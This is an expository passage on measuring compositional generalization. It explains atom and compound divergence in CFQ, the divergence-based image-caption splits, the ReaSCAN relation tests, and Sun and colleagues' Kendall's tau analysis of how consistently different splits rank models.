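The words in a hand-picked set of test pairs may be harder than the average word in training. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) avoid this by choosing the whole split with a formula. They call the basic elements of an example *atoms* and their combinations *compounds*. A good split makes the frequencies of atoms in training and test as similar as possible and the frequencies of compounds as different as possible.

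For example, a model could train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" The test would contain "Who produced Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" Every part of the test questions appears in training and is equally common in both sets, but the combinations are new.

To measure how far a split achieves this, let $p_k$ be the share of item $k$ in training and $q_k$ its share in the test. The *Chernoff coefficient* measures how much the two distributions overlap:

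$$C_\alpha(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_k p_k^{\alpha}\, q_k^{1-\alpha}$$

It is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Atom divergence and compound divergence are then

$$D_A = 1 - C_{0.5}(\text{atoms}), \qquad D_C = 1 - C_{0.1}(\text{compounds})$$

The smaller $\alpha$ for compounds makes it matter more whether a compound occurs in training at all than exactly how often it does. Keysers and colleagues also weight the compounds, so that they don't count overlapping ones twice. Leaving out those weights, these are the values for a toy collection of white and brown horses and dogs:

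| Training | Test | $D_A$ | $D_C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four pairs, 25% each | The same | 0 | 0 |
| White dog and brown horse 40% each, the other two 10% each | The reverse | 0 | 0.07 |
| White dog, brown horse and brown dog, a third each | White horse only | 0.42 | 1 |
| White dog and brown horse, 50% each | White horse and brown dog, 50% each | 0 | 1 |

The second row has a low compound divergence because every test pair occurs in training, though two are fairly rare. The third row is a hand-picked split. "White" and "horse" each make up half of the words in the test but a sixth of those in training, so a low score could mean these two words are difficult. In the last row, the words are equally common in training and test, which rules out that explanation.

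The last row also has a drawback, because every white animal in training is a dog, as in the earlier example of a narrow training set. The problem is less severe in a large dataset, where each word occurs in many combinations and the divergence stays below 1.

Keysers and colleagues applied the method to CFQ, a set of 239,357 questions for a model to translate into database queries. A program built the split by adding one example at a time to training or test, choosing whichever kept the divergences closest to their targets. The final splits had a compound divergence of about 0.7 and an atom divergence of at most 0.02.

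Three networks scored between 97.4% and 98.5% on a random split but only between 14.9% and 18.9% on the splits with maximum compound divergence, despite having about 96,000 training examples. Across many splits, compound divergence explained 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy, while differences in length between training and test examples explained 11% to 22%.

The measure also shows that some splits only look strict. In one older type of split, no query pattern in the test set appears in training. On CFQ, that split has a compound divergence of just 0.008, because the new patterns consist almost entirely of smaller combinations that do appear in training.

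The most common error was leaving out part of the query, such as "female" in a question about a female Spanish film producer. The captioning models also often left out the attribute word in a held-out pair, although their task and training data were completely different.

Even splits with nearly the same divergence can give different results. The networks scored between 29% and 37% on the first of three maximum-divergence splits, so they must have averaged less than half that on the other two. Testing on only the first split would have made the problem look much smaller.

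### Divergence in image captions

*Visually Grounded Concept Composition* adapted this method to matching captions with photographs. The compounds are patterns such as "[something] running on [something]", which a parser extracts from the captions. The researchers removed captions with nouns missing from the training data, then selected the 1,000 images whose patterns contributed most to the divergence. The paper's three models lost 14% to 20% of their accuracy on unfamiliar combinations.

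They also built 16 test sets with compound divergences between 0.15 and 0.31. ViLBERT and COMPOSER both became less accurate as divergence rose, and COMPOSER's relative lead grew. The decline supports the idea that compound divergence measures a source of difficulty for images too. But the highest divergence is less than half of CFQ's, and the paper doesn't describe keeping word frequencies equal, so some of the decline could come from rarer words.

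COMPOSER's lead also depended on the amount of training data. When both models trained on about 30,000 COCO images, COMPOSER was 10% better than ViLBERT at finding the right photograph in Flickr30k. When they trained on all of COCO's training images, ViLBERT led by 46.6% to 44.2%.

### Attributes and relations are different tests

A model can handle new attribute pairs well and still fail on new combinations of relations. *ReaSCAN* (Wu, Ong and colleagues, 2021) tests both in a simple grid world. The model receives a command such as "walk to the red square that is in the same row as a blue circle" and must produce the right sequence of moves.

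ReaSCAN corrects a flaw in an earlier dataset, gSCAN. The gSCAN test held out the phrase "yellow square", but the model had to combine the two words to find the target in only 62.7% of the test items. In another 25.2%, the colour was enough, because nothing else in the grid was yellow. ReaSCAN adds yellow objects that are not squares and squares that are not yellow.

The table shows how often two networks produced exactly the right moves. The graph network represents the objects and the relations between them explicitly.

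| What is new in the test | Basic network | Graph network |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random split) | 79.0% | 99.0% |
| The phrase "yellow square" | 50.4% | 92.3% |
| The phrase "small cylinder" | 51.0% | 87.5% |
| Red squares as targets | 14.7% | 42.1% |
| Two objects in the same command | 52.2% | 69.7% |
| "Same size as" together with "inside of" | 39.4% | 52.8% |
| One relative clause inside another | 25.7% | 22.1% |

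The graph network's accuracy falls to 52.8% when a command combines two relations that never occurred together in training. The length of these commands doesn't explain the drop, since the network gets 98.6% of familiar commands with two relative clauses right. A researcher who tested only "yellow square" would miss this failure and conclude that the network had nearly solved the problem.

The results for yellow and red squares show that accuracy also depends on what the researchers remove from training. For yellow squares, they removed the phrase "yellow square" from the commands, but a yellow square could still be the target of a command such as "walk to the square". For red squares, they also removed every example with a red square as the target, although red squares still appeared in the background. The graph network's accuracy was 50 points lower on red squares than on yellow squares.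 The COCO split is more like the yellow-square test, because some photographs of white horses stay in training.

The graph network does better than the basic network on every test except commands with one clause inside another, where the basic network leads by 3.7 points. The standard deviation between training runs is 1.4 points for the basic network and 2.7 for the graph network. With only three runs of each, the basic network's lead could be due to chance.

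### Do the tests rank models in the same order?

Sun and colleagues examined this question for text models, using 18 splits of four datasets. They trained six models. Two (T5 and BART) had already learned from large amounts of text, three were ordinary networks trained from scratch, and one was designed around a grammar. Two of the datasets, SCAN and COGS, consist of sentences generated by rules, while GeoQuery and Spider contain questions written by people. Four of the splits are random, and the others withhold combinations, patterns or lengths.

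To compare two rankings, Sun and colleagues used *Kendall's τ*. Six models form 15 pairs. If two splits put $A$ of these pairs in the same order and $D$ in the opposite order, then, ignoring ties,

$$\tau = \frac{A - D}{A + D}$$

The rank correlation between two splits is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite rankings, and 0 on average for unrelated ones. The average over all 153 pairs of splits was 0.22, so two splits agreed on the order of two models about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Only 10 of the 153 pairs had a correlation above 0.7.

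Random variation explains only part of the disagreement. When Sun and colleagues retrained the models with different random starting points and tested them on the same split, agreement averaged 0.76, well short of perfect but far above 0.22.

| Splits compared | Average τ |
|---|---|
| Both from datasets written by people | 0.54 |
| Both from rule-generated datasets | 0.22 |
| One of each | 0.19 |
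| Same dataset, different way of splitting | 0.38 |
| Different datasets, same way of splitting | 0.32 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the source of the data matters more than the definition of composition behind the split. The difference between 0.38 and 0.32 is small, so it supports this conclusion only weakly. They have stronger evidence that using the same kind of split on different data doesn't produce similar rankings. When they compared splits that all test sequences longer than those in training, the average was 0.16.

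The overall average may exaggerate the disagreement among realistic tests. SCAN supplies eight of the 18 splits and appears in 108 of the 153 comparisons. It is also the only one of the four datasets in which models translate commands into movements.

Some of the highest agreement between model rankings was between a random split and a compositional one. For example, the rankings on GeoQuery's random split and on a Spider split that withholds query patterns had a τ of 0.84. A high rank on a compositional split may therefore reflect general ability at the task rather than skill at composition, and a score on a random split of the same data helps to distinguish the two.

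Changing the vocabulary can also change which model scores highest. Sun and colleagues replaced certain words in COGS with made-up strings that pretraining text was unlikely to contain. On the compositional test, T5 fell from 82.9% to 50.0% and BART from 78.6% to 44.5%. A transformer trained from scratch rose from 56.1% to 57.6%, moving from third place to first. This suggests that pretraining had helped T5 and BART with words that the split was supposed to withhold, although pretrained models may also find made-up strings harder for other reasons.

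T5's results on SCAN show the risk of relying on one split. One split includes "jump" in training only as a command by itself, then tests the model on longer commands such as "jump twice". T5 scored 95.0%, about the same as on the random split, while no other model got above 0.4%. But on one of SCAN's maximum-divergence splits, T5 scored 11.1%.

On all 14 compositional splits, the six models' average score was lower than on the random split of the same dataset. One split can therefore be enough to show that a model loses accuracy on a particular kind of new combination, if the comparison with seen combinations is fair. Showing that one model composes better than another takes more evidence. If models are ranked on the 24 COCO pairs, the ranking should also hold on other word pairs and on a different collection of photographs. Sun and colleagues' splits all use text alone, so their results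 don't show how closely tests with images would agree.
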